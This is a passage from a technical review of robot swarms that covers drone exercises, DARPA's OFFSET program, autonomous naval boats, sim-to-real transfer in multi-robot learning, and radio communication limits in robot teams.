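The 399 missed targets are a reason to doubt DroneXL's conclusion that the drones work and only the logistics need to catch up. More drones would probably have lengthened the list of unattacked targets before they added many strikes. Units from across the Army reported the same overload, along with crowded airspace and drones that soldiers weren't allowed to repair (Hamilton, 2026, *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future*). Nobody flew 42 drones, so the exercise provides no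 evidence about whether 42 could have coordinated. It had more operators than aircraft, so it tested piloted drones and their supply.

### Bringing more drones

Other units have made more progress with supply. Army Times' *101st soldiers use drones to drop grappling hooks breach razor wire* (2026) reports that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took more than 500 drones to an exercise in Louisiana in April 2026, including about 150 attack drones it had built itself. *Could the Army's light squad vehicle power battlefield drones?* (Williams, 2026) reports that the brigade used its light squad vehicles to keep the drones running. This addresses both battery weight and the trouble with generators, at least for troops who have vehicles. But 500 is the number of drones the brigade brought, not the number it had in the air.

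A shortage of spare parts can also quickly make much of a large inventory unusable. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a unit in which such a shortage left nearly 85% of its Vesper drones unfit for missions. Sharing parts is difficult because, as Hamilton reports, manufacturers make their own batteries and controllers even for nearly identical drones. A brigade with six models therefore has six separate stocks of batteries and can't use a surplus in one to cover a shortage in another.

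Rules can matter as much as equipment. In an earlier exercise in Louisiana observed by Defense One (2024), heat cut flights to 20 minutes, with only a few of those minutes over the target. The soldiers kept a fresh drone ready to replace each one that returned, but flight-safety rules forbade operating two at once, so the replacement couldn't take over before the first drone left. Any team algorithm that relies on overlapping shifts would have failed there, even if it had worked well in simulation.

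### OFFSET: one operator, many vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET program is much better evidence about coordination. It ran from 2017 to 2021, and DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes its goal as using large teams of air and ground robots to help small infantry units in cities. In the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, the program's manager explains that he wanted one operator instead of 100 to 250 soldiers with joysticks.

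*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how CCAST, one of the two main teams, controlled its swarm. A single commander in a virtual-reality headset loads a mission plan. A program called the dispatcher then gives each task to the nearest free vehicles with the right sensors. To inspect a building, for example, it sends four drones to look at the sides and a fifth to look at the roof. Each vehicle plans its own route and uses the others' reported positions to avoid them. A drone that can't find a clear route is "blocked". It hovers and keeps trying until it finds one or its battery runs low.

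CCAST had intended to bring at least 250 vehicles to the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, but ended up with 183 (139 drones and 44 ground robots). Brown and Adams attribute the shortfall to "uncontrollable circumstances" without elaborating. In the session they analyze, on November 16, the team set out 91 vehicles and deployed 74, many of them more than once. Other sessions used different numbers, so 74 may not be the most the team deployed in a session.

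A lack of launch space probably explains much of the drop from 183 to 91. The vehicles were less than half a meter across, but their GPS positions could be wrong by up to five meters, so the team's procedure was to place them five meters apart before launch. DARPA had deliberately made the launch area small. It consisted of three strips, the longest a road 6 meters wide and 142 meters long. Based on their dimensions alone, the three strips hold about 99 vehicles at that spacing, and power lines along the road ruled out some positions. Drone light shows avoid most of this problem because they launch in rows and follow paths planned in advance.

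The published record gives no total for vehicles lost in crashes, but it does describe drones removed under the game's rules. DARPA had placed coded markers around the town to represent bombs and enemy fighters, and a drone that came too close had to fly home and land. Most of the drones in the air had returned within 15 minutes because they had been "hit", had finished their tasks or were low on power. A robot acting as a medic then revived the "hit" drones, people changed the batteries, and the commander launched the drones again.

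### How well the simulator predicted the crowding

Before the exercise, Brown and Adams simulated 1,600 launches in models of two military training towns. Wider spacing shortened the total time drones spent blocked, but spacing beyond four meters brought little further gain. Launching in two or three waves, 90 seconds apart, usually helped, but six waves could be worse than two.

They also found that the number of blocks was a misleading measure. The tightest layout in the Fort Campbell model was one of the worst and produced some of the longest blocks, but it had the fewest because drones stuck over the launch area never got far enough to be blocked anywhere else.

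Afterward they ran the real plan from November 16 through the simulator 20 times and compared the first hour:

| | Real session | Simulated, average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocks at the start | 31 | 38 | 9.4 |
| Blocks of up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 | 23.6 |
| Blocks of 30 to 60 seconds | 46 | 17 | 3.2 |

The first two rows agree well, and this is one of the few direct comparisons between a simulated and a real outdoor swarm. Brown and Adams report a correlation of 0.996 between the real and simulated durations, but most blocks were short in both cases, and two histograms that share one very tall bar correlate strongly even if their smaller bars differ. Blocks of 30 to 60 seconds were 2.7 times as common in reality as in simulation, a difference of about nine standard deviations.

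Part of the difference comes from the commander, who stopped some drones, adjusted the height of others and sent out many extra orders, none of which the simulation included. The simulation also had no enemy, so simulated drones crowded around a heavily defended building where the real ones had already been "hit". It assumed a battery life of 22 minutes for one drone model and 30 for another, while real flights lasted 10 to 20.

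Brown and Adams compared the simulator with the November 16 session partly because the radio network had no outages that day. They left out the November 17 session, when gusts of up to 29 miles per hour disrupted the team's operations. The simulator predicted crowding fairly well on a day when the network worked, but nobody has shown that it would have done so in the wind.

The other main OFFSET team came closer to meeting its aims. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes its system, RISE, which the team tested at five urban training ranges over four years. The final exercise tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 autonomous vehicles, and the developers report that RISE made this possible. They also write that experience from earlier exercises let them field large swarms consistently by the last two. This is the developers' own account, but it is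 consistent with the program's schedule, which sent the same team back outdoors about every six months.

Claims about swarm size need some care because some of the vehicles may be virtual. CCAST could add virtual vehicles to a live session and substitute them for real ones in strong wind, and its control software treated both alike. Virtual drones can test whether one person can manage a large team, but not whether that many machines can share the air, because they can't block a real drone over the launch area.

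### Boats and ground vehicles

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, among them Paul Scerri and Abhinav Valada, tested cooperative robot boats in the early 2010s. Each was a small airboat that used a smartphone as its computer and was driven by a fan above the water, so weeds couldn't foul a propeller. In one trial, a team of the boats autonomously sampled a lake and mapped its dissolved oxygen. The coordination was easy, though, because slow boats on a wide lake rarely get in one another's way, and a boat that stops can float until someone collects it.

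In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents in the US Navy's tests of autonomous boats. In one, a boat stalled off California, and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside companies.

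The collision bears on coordination because one autonomous boat failed to avoid another, but it is unclear whether the moving boat failed to detect the other or detected it and didn't turn. The towing accident involved only one autonomous boat. ifeng reports a more successful use, in which American forces rescued a helicopter's stranded crew with a Saronic boat during the 2026 war with Iran, but that boat was working alone.

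Battery life has been less of a problem for ground vehicles. CCAST's ground robots could run for a whole session of three and a half hours on one battery. After an exercise in Louisiana in March 2026, a brigade commander in the 82nd Airborne said that his autonomous vehicles were "legitimately getting where they need to go", according to Axios' *Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight* (2026). This is one officer's impression of how well the vehicles navigate, not a test of how well they work as a team.

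| Cause | Trial | Effect | What controlled the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and sun | Project Convergence, 2026 | Servers overheated and some drones had to land | Mostly one pilot per drone |
| Gusts | Project Convergence, 2026 | Drones at risk of hitting hillsides | Mostly one pilot per drone |
| Ridges | Project Convergence, 2026 | Lost signals; scouts moved antennas to reconnect | Mostly one pilot per drone |
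| Helicopters in the same airspace | Project Convergence, 2026 | Five-drone swarm turned back | Described as a swarm |
| Slow charging, unsteady generators and radio interference | 82nd Airborne, 2025 | Four drones in the air instead of 42 | Eleven operators for four drones |
| GPS error and a small launch area | OFFSET, CCAST team, 2021 | 91 of 183 vehicles set out, 74 deployed; drones blocked after launch | Autonomous coordination under one commander |
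| Gusts of up to 29 miles per hour | OFFSET, CCAST team, 2021 | Disrupted operations | Autonomous coordination under one commander |
| Software failures and human error | US Navy boats, 2025 | One collision and one capsized support boat | Autonomous boats from different makers |
| None reported; aims met by the developers' account | OFFSET, RISE team, 2021 | One operator able to command more than 150 vehicles | Autonomous coordination under one operator |

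## Mismatched timing, physics and simulator shortcuts

Brown and Adams's simulator underestimated how long CCAST's drones would block one another, but the error affected only a forecast because the drones hadn't learned their behavior in the simulator. Simulator errors are a greater risk for a team that learns its policy in simulation, because training fits the policy to the simulator, errors included, and each robot also learns to rely on how its teammates move there.

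### When robots fall out of step

When a simulator moves all the robots in step, every action takes the same time, but real actions vary in length. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a robot car that needs about a second to move forward one block from a standstill, but less if it is already moving. A car finishes its current action before starting another, and by then its teammates may already have started their next actions.

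Suppose robots A and B share a crossing one cell wide. A is just south of it, facing the wrong way, so it has to turn, drive in and drive out. B comes from the west and enters the crossing on its third move. In the simulator, A leaves during step 3 just as B enters. Training rewards this because neither robot has to wait.

On the real robots, let a turn take 1.5 seconds, a move from a standstill 1.0 and a continued move 0.7:

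| | A in simulation | A in reality | B in simulation | B in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action ends | Step 1, turned | 1.5 s | Step 1, two cells away | 1.0 s |
| Second action ends | Step 2, in the crossing | 2.5 s | Step 2, next to the crossing | 1.7 s |
| Third action ends | Step 3, out of the crossing | 3.2 s | Step 3, in the crossing | 2.4 s |

If both robots carry out the sequence they learned, they collide in the crossing.

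They can see each other, so they might still avoid this. But when A finishes its turn, B is already most of the way to the cell next to the crossing, one cell further along than it ever was at that point in training. When B arrives, A is still south of the crossing instead of in it. Each robot's position occurred in training but this combination didn't, so training never corrected what the policy does there.

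The robots collide if both drive on. If both stop, the state stays the same, so a deterministic policy will keep them stopped indefinitely. One has to go while the other waits, but they were never trained to make that choice.

A brief stop also makes the next meeting harder. B has to start again from a standstill, so its next move takes 1.0 second instead of 0.7, and it reaches the next shared space later than its teammates learned to expect. The robots' timing can diverge even if none of them stops. With the same durations, a robot that drives straight finishes ten actions in 7.3 seconds, when a teammate that alternates turns and moves is still on its sixth. Late messages would make coordination even harder.

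### Tencent's construction robots

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Tencent's robotics laboratory, studied this problem using robot cars that carry hollow blocks and folding ramps. In a cooperative task, the cars build the letters "TPX". In a competitive task, two teams each try to build a two-story structure with only enough material for one.

The teams trained in a fast simulator based on pyBullet, where all the cars act in step. They were then tested in a slower, more realistic simulator based on Gazebo, where the cars move continuously and finish their actions at different times, as the real cars do. A competitive run counts as a success if either team finishes its structure.

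| Training method | Cooperative, training simulator | Cooperative, realistic simulator | Competitive, training simulator | Competitive, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9 ± 0.7% | 46.7 ± 20.5% | 72.8 ± 4.0% | 43.3 ± 17.0% |
| Domain randomization | 90.0 ± 7.9% | 50.0 ± 14.1% | 73.3 ± 2.3% | 46.7 ± 4.7% |
| Unfamiliar starting states | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 66.7 ± 12.5% | 75.7 ± 8.1% | 53.3 ± 9.4% |
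| Both | 99.4 ± 0.4% | 76.7 ± 4.7% | 72.1 ± 5.7% | 66.7 ± 12.5% |

This table compares two simulators. Zhao and colleagues use "sim-to-real gap" as shorthand for the difference between them, but none of these figures come from physical robots. Timing may not account for the whole drop, because one simulator also moves the cars in discrete jumps while the other moves them continuously.

Domain randomization varies a simulator's properties during training so that the policy tolerates differences between the simulator and reality. In the unusual version used here, the simulator replaced 30% of the cars' actions with "stop" to imitate actions that fail. On its own, this produced one extra success in 30 runs on each task, which is no evidence of a benefit.

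Training from unfamiliar states worked better. Zhao and colleagues ran a trained team in the realistic simulator, recorded the states it reached, and used 15 of them as starting points for more training in the fast simulator. In the crossing example, the robots would start practicing with A still south of the crossing and B already beside it.

Each figure for the realistic simulator comes from three separately trained teams with ten runs each. The reported spread implies that the three standard teams succeeded in 2, 5 and 7 of their ten cooperative runs, and the three that used both remedies succeeded in 7, 8 and 8. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because results clearly vary a lot between training runs. Zhao and colleagues also took the new starting states from the simulator they used for the test, so the gain might be smaller in a setting that supplied none of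 them.

Zhao and colleagues describe their results on physical cars but give no figures. They write that policies taken straight from the training simulator had a relatively low success rate. They also show a real car using a tactic learned in simulation, driving into the other team's area and raising a block to obstruct the building work. A learned team strategy can therefore work on real robots, but nobody has published how often this one does.

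### Varying the simulator

Domain randomization more often varies physical properties such as mass, friction and motor strength. The simulator draws new values from a chosen range during training, and the policy is trained to maximize its average reward across them. If the real values fall within that range, the policy has trained under similar conditions.

Zhao and colleagues point out that this gets harder with more agents, because the designer has to vary the relations between agents as well as each agent's own properties. Suppose each robot has three uncertain properties, and each pair has one more, such as the friction between them when they touch. For n robots, the number of quantities to vary is:

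3n + n(n − 1)/2

That is 3 parameters for one robot, 7 for two and 52 for eight. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for each would take 8 simulations for one robot, 128 for two and about 4.5 quadrillion for eight. Random sampling avoids running every combination, but it may miss the one that makes two particular robots collide.

Wider ranges also tend to make a policy too cautious, because it must cope with every simulated condition. Suppose a robot can go through a crossing first or wait. Going earns 1 point if it works and loses 5 if the robots collide, while waiting always earns 0.6. If the simulated conditions cause a collision 2% of the time, going earns 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 on average, so the robot learns to go. If a wider range raises the collision rate to 10%, going earns only 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so the robot learns to wait, even on a dry floor with good brakes. This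 caution slows a single robot down, and when two such robots meet at a crossing, both may wait forever.

Randomization also can't help with an effect that the simulator leaves out. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a robotic version of Klask, a two-player table game in which each player moves a striker with a magnet under the board. Their first policies, trained with idealized motors and domain randomization, failed immediately on the hardware. The real motors couldn't follow the commands because they have friction, delay and less torque at high speed.

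The team then recorded 12.5 minutes of real motion and trained a small neural network to predict each striker's next velocity from the last ten time steps. Policies trained with that network in place of the idealized motors worked on the hardware without domain randomization and scored consistently against stationary and random opponents.

This is good evidence that a missing motor effect can be decisive, but weaker evidence about team performance. Ramachandran and colleagues don't compare the same policy's scores in simulation and on the table, so their success doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that accurate models of single robots can still mispredict a chase.

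Aljalbout and colleagues report that measuring a real system and matching the simulator to it has repeatedly proved crucial to successful transfer. They describe racing drones, trained in simulation, that beat human champions, so simulators are good enough for some very demanding tasks. However, most of the successes they describe involve one robot at a time.

### Making actions end in the same place

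Another approach is to give the policy actions whose results differ less between simulation and reality. In *IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses an action such as "move ahead 0.2 meters", and a controller on the vehicle sets the motor commands. The controller measures how far the vehicle has moved and keeps correcting until it has gone the right distance. On a slippery floor, the controller has to make more corrections, but the vehicle still ends up roughly where it would in simulation.

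IDEA also synchronizes the vehicles' actions. Each vehicle signals when it is ready for its next action. One vehicle acts as coordinator, waits until all are ready, and then signals them to start together. In the crossing example, B would wait after its first move until A had finished turning.

Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how much performance the remaining errors can cost:

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γLε / (1 − γ)

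V is the expected discounted reward, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. ε is a limit on the average distance between the states that the same joint action produces in simulation and in reality. L is the most that V can change per unit of that distance. Halving ε halves the overall limit. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 19 when γ is 0.95 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so small errors can matter a great deal in long tasks.

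The limit guarantees less when robots pass so close to one another that a difference of a few centimeters determines whether they collide. L is then very large, so even a small ε permits a large loss.

Liu and colleagues tested IDEA on two ground vehicles, with ten real runs of each of four tasks. They compared it with domain randomization and with two methods, RMA and HIM, that estimate the physical conditions from the robot's recent motion. Such estimates can in principle make a policy less timid, because it doesn't have to prepare for every condition at once. Counting each run without a collision or a timeout as a success gives:

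| Successes in ten runs | IDEA | Domain randomization | RMA | HIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Obstacles | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Narrow gate | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maze | 8 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

IDEA had no collisions in 40 runs. Its vehicles moved 0.194 meters on average when the simulator predicted 0.20, while those trained with domain randomization moved 0.134. IDEA's ready signals are meant to make both vehicles finish in the same number of steps, and they always did. With the other methods, the average difference was between 5.6 and 11.5 steps.

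The comparison probably overstates IDEA's advantage. All three rival methods produced forward steps about 30% too short, and most of their failures were timeouts. A vehicle that moves 0.134 meters per step needs about 50% more steps to cover the same distance, so it can run out of time even when coordination works. Simply recalibrating the speed commands might have removed much of the difference. The experiment also tested the distance controller and the ready signals together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

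Liu and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for every robot takes time. The delay grows with the size of the team. If each robot has an independent 10% chance of being slow on any step, a team of two has a slow step 19% of the time, and a team of twenty 88% of the time. A lost ready signal could hold up the whole team. The tests also used motion capture to locate the vehicles, and the obstacles never moved, so the results provide little evidence about performance in open environments.

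### How optimization exploits a simulator's errors

A simulator error can do more damage when a policy learns to exploit it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation simply by abusing the simulator's inaccuracies. This can happen even when the training algorithm works correctly, because it is designed to find whatever scores highest in the simulator.

Suppose 100 policies would all score 50 on real robots, and simulator error shifts each score up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The best simulated score will be about 62.5 on average, but the winning policy will still score 50 in reality. Searching 10,000 policies would raise the best simulated score to about 69, making the forecast less accurate without improving real performance.

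Experiments at the Université Libre de Bruxelles show how this affects swarms. *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared four ways of writing software for 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 7 centimeters across. One, EvoStick, evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. Another, AutoMoDe-Vanilla, combines ready-made modules: six behaviors, such as exploring or moving toward a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor.

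Five swarm researchers also took part. Each defined a task and then had four hours to write software for a colleague's task in any way they liked. On another day, each had four hours to solve a different task using only Vanilla's modules. Nobody could try the software on real robots before the final test.

Across the five tasks, the researchers who had to use the modules did best on the robots, and Vanilla came second. EvoStick and the unrestricted researchers did significantly worse than both. The unrestricted researchers' software had scored well in simulation, so people can also tune their work to a simulator's quirks without noticing.

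The one exception to this pattern was the task in which the robots had to spread out over a large area and stay connected. EvoStick was one of the two best methods on the physical robots, and Vanilla's performance dropped more than EvoStick's in the move from simulation.

A larger study from the same laboratory, *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021), suggests that better optimization doesn't solve the problem. It tested nine methods that evolve neural networks, some far more sophisticated than EvoStick. In simulation, the networks did about as well as the software from Chocolate, a later version of AutoMoDe, and sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than robots that moved at random, and the differences among the nine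 disappeared. Researchers call it a rank inversion when the method that does better in simulation does worse on real robots.

The random robots are an important control because nobody had optimized their behavior, so it couldn't depend on the simulator's errors. They scored about the same in simulation and reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the evolved networks had come to rely on its errors. All the methods used the standard precautions of simulated noise and varied starting positions during training, but these weren't enough.

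The videos show some of the errors. Simulated robots slipped past one another and along the walls, while real ones got stuck. The simulated robots were also identical, but the real ones had slightly different sensors and motors, so some paths that were smooth circles in simulation came out squashed. Both problems got worse where robots crowded together, so they were partly failures of coordination.

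### Why fewer options can help

The researchers explain these results with a standard idea from machine learning, the trade-off between bias and variance. For a prediction with squared error, it takes this form:

expected error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

Bias is error from having too few options to fit the problem well, while variance is error from fitting the particular training data too closely. In these experiments, the simulator takes the place of the training data. EvoStick's network in the 2021 study had 50 adjustable weights and could react to tiny details of the simulated sensors. Vanilla had fewer ways to fit such details because it could combine at most four behaviors, with at most four exits from each.

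Vanilla and EvoStick also search for solutions differently, but this doesn't explain Vanilla's advantage. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012), in *AutoMoDe*, used Vanilla's search procedure to train EvoStick's kind of network, and the result never did better than EvoStick.

It is harder to tell whether Vanilla does better because it has fewer options or because people chose good ones. Its movement behaviors include obstacle avoidance, while the evolved networks had to learn to avoid walls in a simulator that modeled friction incorrectly. Good obstacle avoidance could explain part of the result even if the number of options didn't matter. Either explanation supports similar advice for engineers, which is to write the parts that interact with the physical world by hand, test them on a real robot, and let the optimizer combine them.

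### Testing in a second simulator

Testing a policy in a second simulator should reveal whether it depends on the quirks of the first. *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, by Ligot and Birattari, calls this second simulator a pseudo-reality. It doesn't have to be more realistic than the first. In *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, for example, the pseudo-reality is the same simulator with different amounts of noise in the sensors and wheels and a different rate of lost messages.

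Ligot and Birattari designed swarm software in one simulator and tested it in another that they had no reason to consider more complex. Performance still dropped. They had picked the second simulator by trial and error to reproduce earlier results on robots, which could have biased the experiment. They therefore repeated it with many simulators drawn at random from around the original, and performance dropped again. This shows that a policy can fail outside its original simulator even without the extra complexity of the real world.

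The practical question is whether such a test predicts performance on real robots. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, gathered 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies that had already tested them on e-pucks. They then compared the real scores with three kinds of forecast:

| | Original simulator | Chosen pseudo-reality | One random pseudo-reality |
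|---|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Picked the better of two controllers | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Average loss from wrong picks | 26% | 22% | 24% |

The error is the difference between the forecast and the real score, divided by the real score and then squared. An error of 1.0 therefore means the forecast was off by 100% of the real score, and an error of 0.26 means it was off by about 51%.

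Most of the improvement came from evolved networks. Their median error fell from almost 26 in the original simulator to 1 in the chosen pseudo-reality. An error of 26 means the forecast was off by about five times the real score. Software built from modules already had an error of only 0.1, and a second simulator made little difference.

The pseudo-realities were much worse at predicting which of two controllers would perform better. For pairs from the same family, such as two evolved networks, every predictor was right less than half the time. Judging from the overall figures, for pairs from different families the chosen pseudo-reality was right about two-thirds of the time, and the original simulator only about half. A second simulator is therefore an easy way to catch a design method that depends too heavily on the first, but it can't replace robot tests for choosing between two similar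 policies. *Towards applied swarm robotics* likewise treats pseudo-reality as the minimum check when robot experiments aren't possible.

### Moving to another robot

In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) tested the deployment gap between two real robot models, using three e-pucks and three Mercators. A Mercator is about three times as large as an e-puck and has three times the top speed. Its sensors give the control software the same kinds of readings, and the team scaled the arenas to the robots, so this transfer was much easier than one to a robot with different abilities.

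The design methods Chocolate and EvoStick produced 120 controllers for three tasks: gathering, foraging and exploring a grid. In simulation, EvoStick's controllers did better on the robots they were designed for. After the move to the other robot, Chocolate's did better, which is another rank inversion. On the physical robots, both methods' controllers performed worse after the move, but Chocolate's transferred better.

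Unexpectedly, EvoStick's software worked better on real Mercators than on real e-pucks, even though EvoStick was developed for e-pucks. So the size of the sim-to-real gap depends on the robot as well as the design method. Each swarm had only three robots, so the experiment had little of the crowding that had made the errors worse in swarms of 20.

The best results came from rerunning the design method for the new robot instead of copying the finished controller. Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in the journal version of the study. Computing time need not be an obstacle, since the two automatic methods in the 2014 experiment took only about 2 hours and 20 minutes per task on a computing cluster. But engineers also need a simulator model of the new robot, and that model's errors may differ from those of the old robot's model.

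## Lost, late and crowded communication

IDEA's two vehicles could start each action together because their ready signals arrived. But messages between robots spread through a cave or a town often arrive late or not at all, and adding robots tends to make this worse.

In *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*, Gielis, Shankar and Prorok (2022) trace much of the trouble to radios that weren't designed for robots. Most teams use Wi-Fi or something similar, which makes a "best effort" to deliver each message but doesn't guarantee that it will arrive, or when. But many control algorithms implicitly assume that all the robots update at the same moment, which requires a firm limit on delay.

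### From sender to receiver

A radio signal weakens with distance, and reflections make its strength fluctuate. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulate this with a standard model called Rayleigh fading. At one of their settings, the probability that a message arrives over d meters works out as:

P = exp(−(d / 22.7)³)

That gives 99% at 5 meters, 92% at 10, 50% at 20 and less than 1% at 40. The setting is meant to cause losses on a small grid, and real radios reach much further, but a real link can still go from good to useless over a fairly short distance. The model also leaves out walls. Underground, a robot that turns a corner can lose a strong link almost at once.

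Other transmitters, including some on the robots themselves, can also drown out the signal. At the Subterranean Challenge's 2020 urban event, ground robots from a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, searched for hidden phones by sending out Bluetooth queries. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team discovered afterward that these queries were significantly degrading the robots' own network, which used the same frequency band. The team, which later tied for the top score in the challenge's physical final, removed Bluetooth from the ground robots and relied on the phones' Wi-Fi signals instead.

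New hardware caused a similar problem several times. A device on one robot would send a constant stream of data to every address on that robot's internal network, and the radio would pass it on to the whole team of robots. The network kept working but performed worse, and someone had to analyze the traffic by hand to find the device responsible. The researchers eventually set the radios to forward data only from the robots' main computers and the base station.

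Relays extend a network's range by forwarding messages. If each hop succeeds independently with probability q, a message gets through k hops with probability qᵏ. Five hops at 95% deliver 77% of messages, and five at 80% deliver only 33%. Allowing three tries per hop raises the success rate of an 80% hop to 99.2% and that of the five-hop route to 96%, but the extra tries take up airtime and add delay. They also help little if the link stays down longer than the retries last.

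A message that does arrive may be out of date. If a drone flies at 1.5 meters per second and its position report takes two seconds to arrive, the drone may be 3 meters from its reported position. *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compares a naive estimator, which treats each measurement as current when it arrives, with one that allows for the delay by re-estimating positions. The second estimator needs more computation and requires the receiver to know how old each measurement is.

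Missing data can be less harmful than wrong data. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) uses simulated tasks to test teams under poor communication. In one task, robots combine their detections by taking the highest value reported. Late or missing messages did little damage because each robot could already see its own area well. But this method can't remove an outdated report of an obstacle that has since moved.

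### Why a shared channel gets worse as robots join

Radios within range of one another usually have to share a channel. The simplest method, pure ALOHA, lets each radio transmit without checking whether the channel is free. If n robots each send r messages per second at random times, and each message lasts τ seconds, a message avoids every other with probability:

P = e^(−2(n − 1)rτ)

Wi-Fi radios listen first and wait if the channel is busy. If they took turns perfectly, no messages would collide, but they would have to queue. The channel would be busy for a fraction ρ = nrτ of the time, and the average time to send a message, including the wait, would be:

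T = τ(1 + ρ / (2(1 − ρ)))

Suppose each robot sends ten messages per second and each message lasts one millisecond:

| Robots | Messages that get through without listening | Total delivered per second without listening | Average delay with perfect turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 84 | 1.1 ms |
| 50 | 38% | 188 | 1.5 ms |
| 99 | 14% | 139 | 51 ms |
| 200 | 2% | 37 | Grows without limit |

If robots transmit without first checking whether the channel is free, 99 robots get fewer messages through in total than 50 do. If they take turns perfectly, going from 50 robots to 99 makes the average delay more than 30 times as long, and at 100 the channel is full.

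Real Wi-Fi radios don't take turns perfectly, partly because two that can't hear each other may both transmit to a third at the same time. Gielis and colleagues write that Wi-Fi's delay has no upper limit and that it delivers a smaller share of messages as robots join. They also warn that many protocols fall far short of their rated bandwidth when many robots talk directly to one another. The calculation that the Robotarium's Wi-Fi could serve more than two thousand robots is therefore weak evidence of how many could communicate without a central server.

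More powerful radios can make crowding worse. On open ground, doubling the range puts four times as many robots within range of each transmission. Message traffic also grows faster than team size if every robot sends a separate message to every other, since 8 robots send 56 messages per round and 16 send 240.

Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, report that each CSIRO robot shared a new piece of its map every five seconds. At the 2020 urban event, this averaged about 270 kilobits per second for a representative robot. Because every robot shared every piece, each added robot increased the bandwidth required.

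For the 2021 final, the robots stopped sending pieces of map data that largely repeated earlier ones. They generated an average of 21.5 megabytes each in the hour-long run, or about 48 kilobits per second, though the courses were different and some robots broke down. The filter failed on one fallen robot, which kept producing new map data because successive scans from the position it had landed in weren't similar enough to discard.

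Kottege and colleagues also write that their simulator modeled communication poorly. The full fleet was often ready only shortly before an event, and the team then had extensive difficulties with the extra communication traffic.

Mobile phone networks avoid much of the crowding because a base station schedules when each device transmits. But they need infrastructure, which a collapsed mine won't have, and 4G takes about 50 milliseconds to give a device access to the channel. The networks' antennas are also set up to serve people on the ground, so drones can fly out of coverage.

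### Losses that come in bursts

Simulators often drop each message independently. With 10% loss, the probability of losing ten particular messages in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Real losses tend to cluster because a robot behind a wall stays there for a while.

The Gilbert–Elliott model represents this by switching each link between a good state and a bad one. If the bad state loses every message, p is the average loss and s is the probability that one loss follows another, ten consecutive messages disappear with probability:

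P = p × s⁹

If outages last 20 messages on average, the probability that a lost message is followed by another loss is s = 0.95. With the same 10% average loss, the probability of losing ten messages in a row is 0.1 × 0.95⁹, or about 6%.

The difference matters when engineers decide how a robot should respond to missing messages. Suppose a robot receives ten messages per second from a teammate and stops after missing ten in a row. It would stop about once every 35 years if losses were independent, but about once every 32 seconds with the bursty losses. A test with independent losses would almost certainly never trigger the stop, so engineers would not see what happens when several robots stop in the same corridor.

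Even a simulation that models bursty message loss can make outages too short. In Lott and Honary's simulation, an outage at 10% average loss lasts between five and six messages, or a few seconds for their robots. Hudson and colleagues report that single robots and small groups lost contact with the base for up to ten minutes at the urban event.

### Agreeing on a number

Some teams have to agree on a shared value, such as a common heading. In a standard method, each robot repeatedly moves its own value toward the values it receives. Suppose robot A starts at 0 and robot B at 10, and each moves halfway toward the other. Both reach 5, the average of their starting values. If B's first message never arrives, A stays at 0 while B moves to 5. After the next exchange they agree on 2.5, and neither robot has any sign of the error.

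If both messages are lost, the only harm is delay. A long outage that splits the team is worse, because each half can settle on its own value. The robots could wait for confirmation before changing their values, but that takes more messages, and the last confirmation can also be lost.

*Multi-robot Rigid Formation Navigation via Synchronous Motion and Discrete-time Communication-Control Optimization* (2025) reports a physical test of close coordination over Wi-Fi. Small wheeled robots called TurtleBots carried a wooden board together with no information about how likely each command was to arrive, though they kept formation somewhat less accurately than in simulation. The real robots also had sensor and motion errors, so the radio may account for only part of the difference.

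### Auctions with missing bids

Auctions are a common way to divide tasks among robots. Each robot bids according to how efficiently it can do a task, the robots exchange bids, and the best bid wins. If a bid is lost, two robots can each record itself as the winner.

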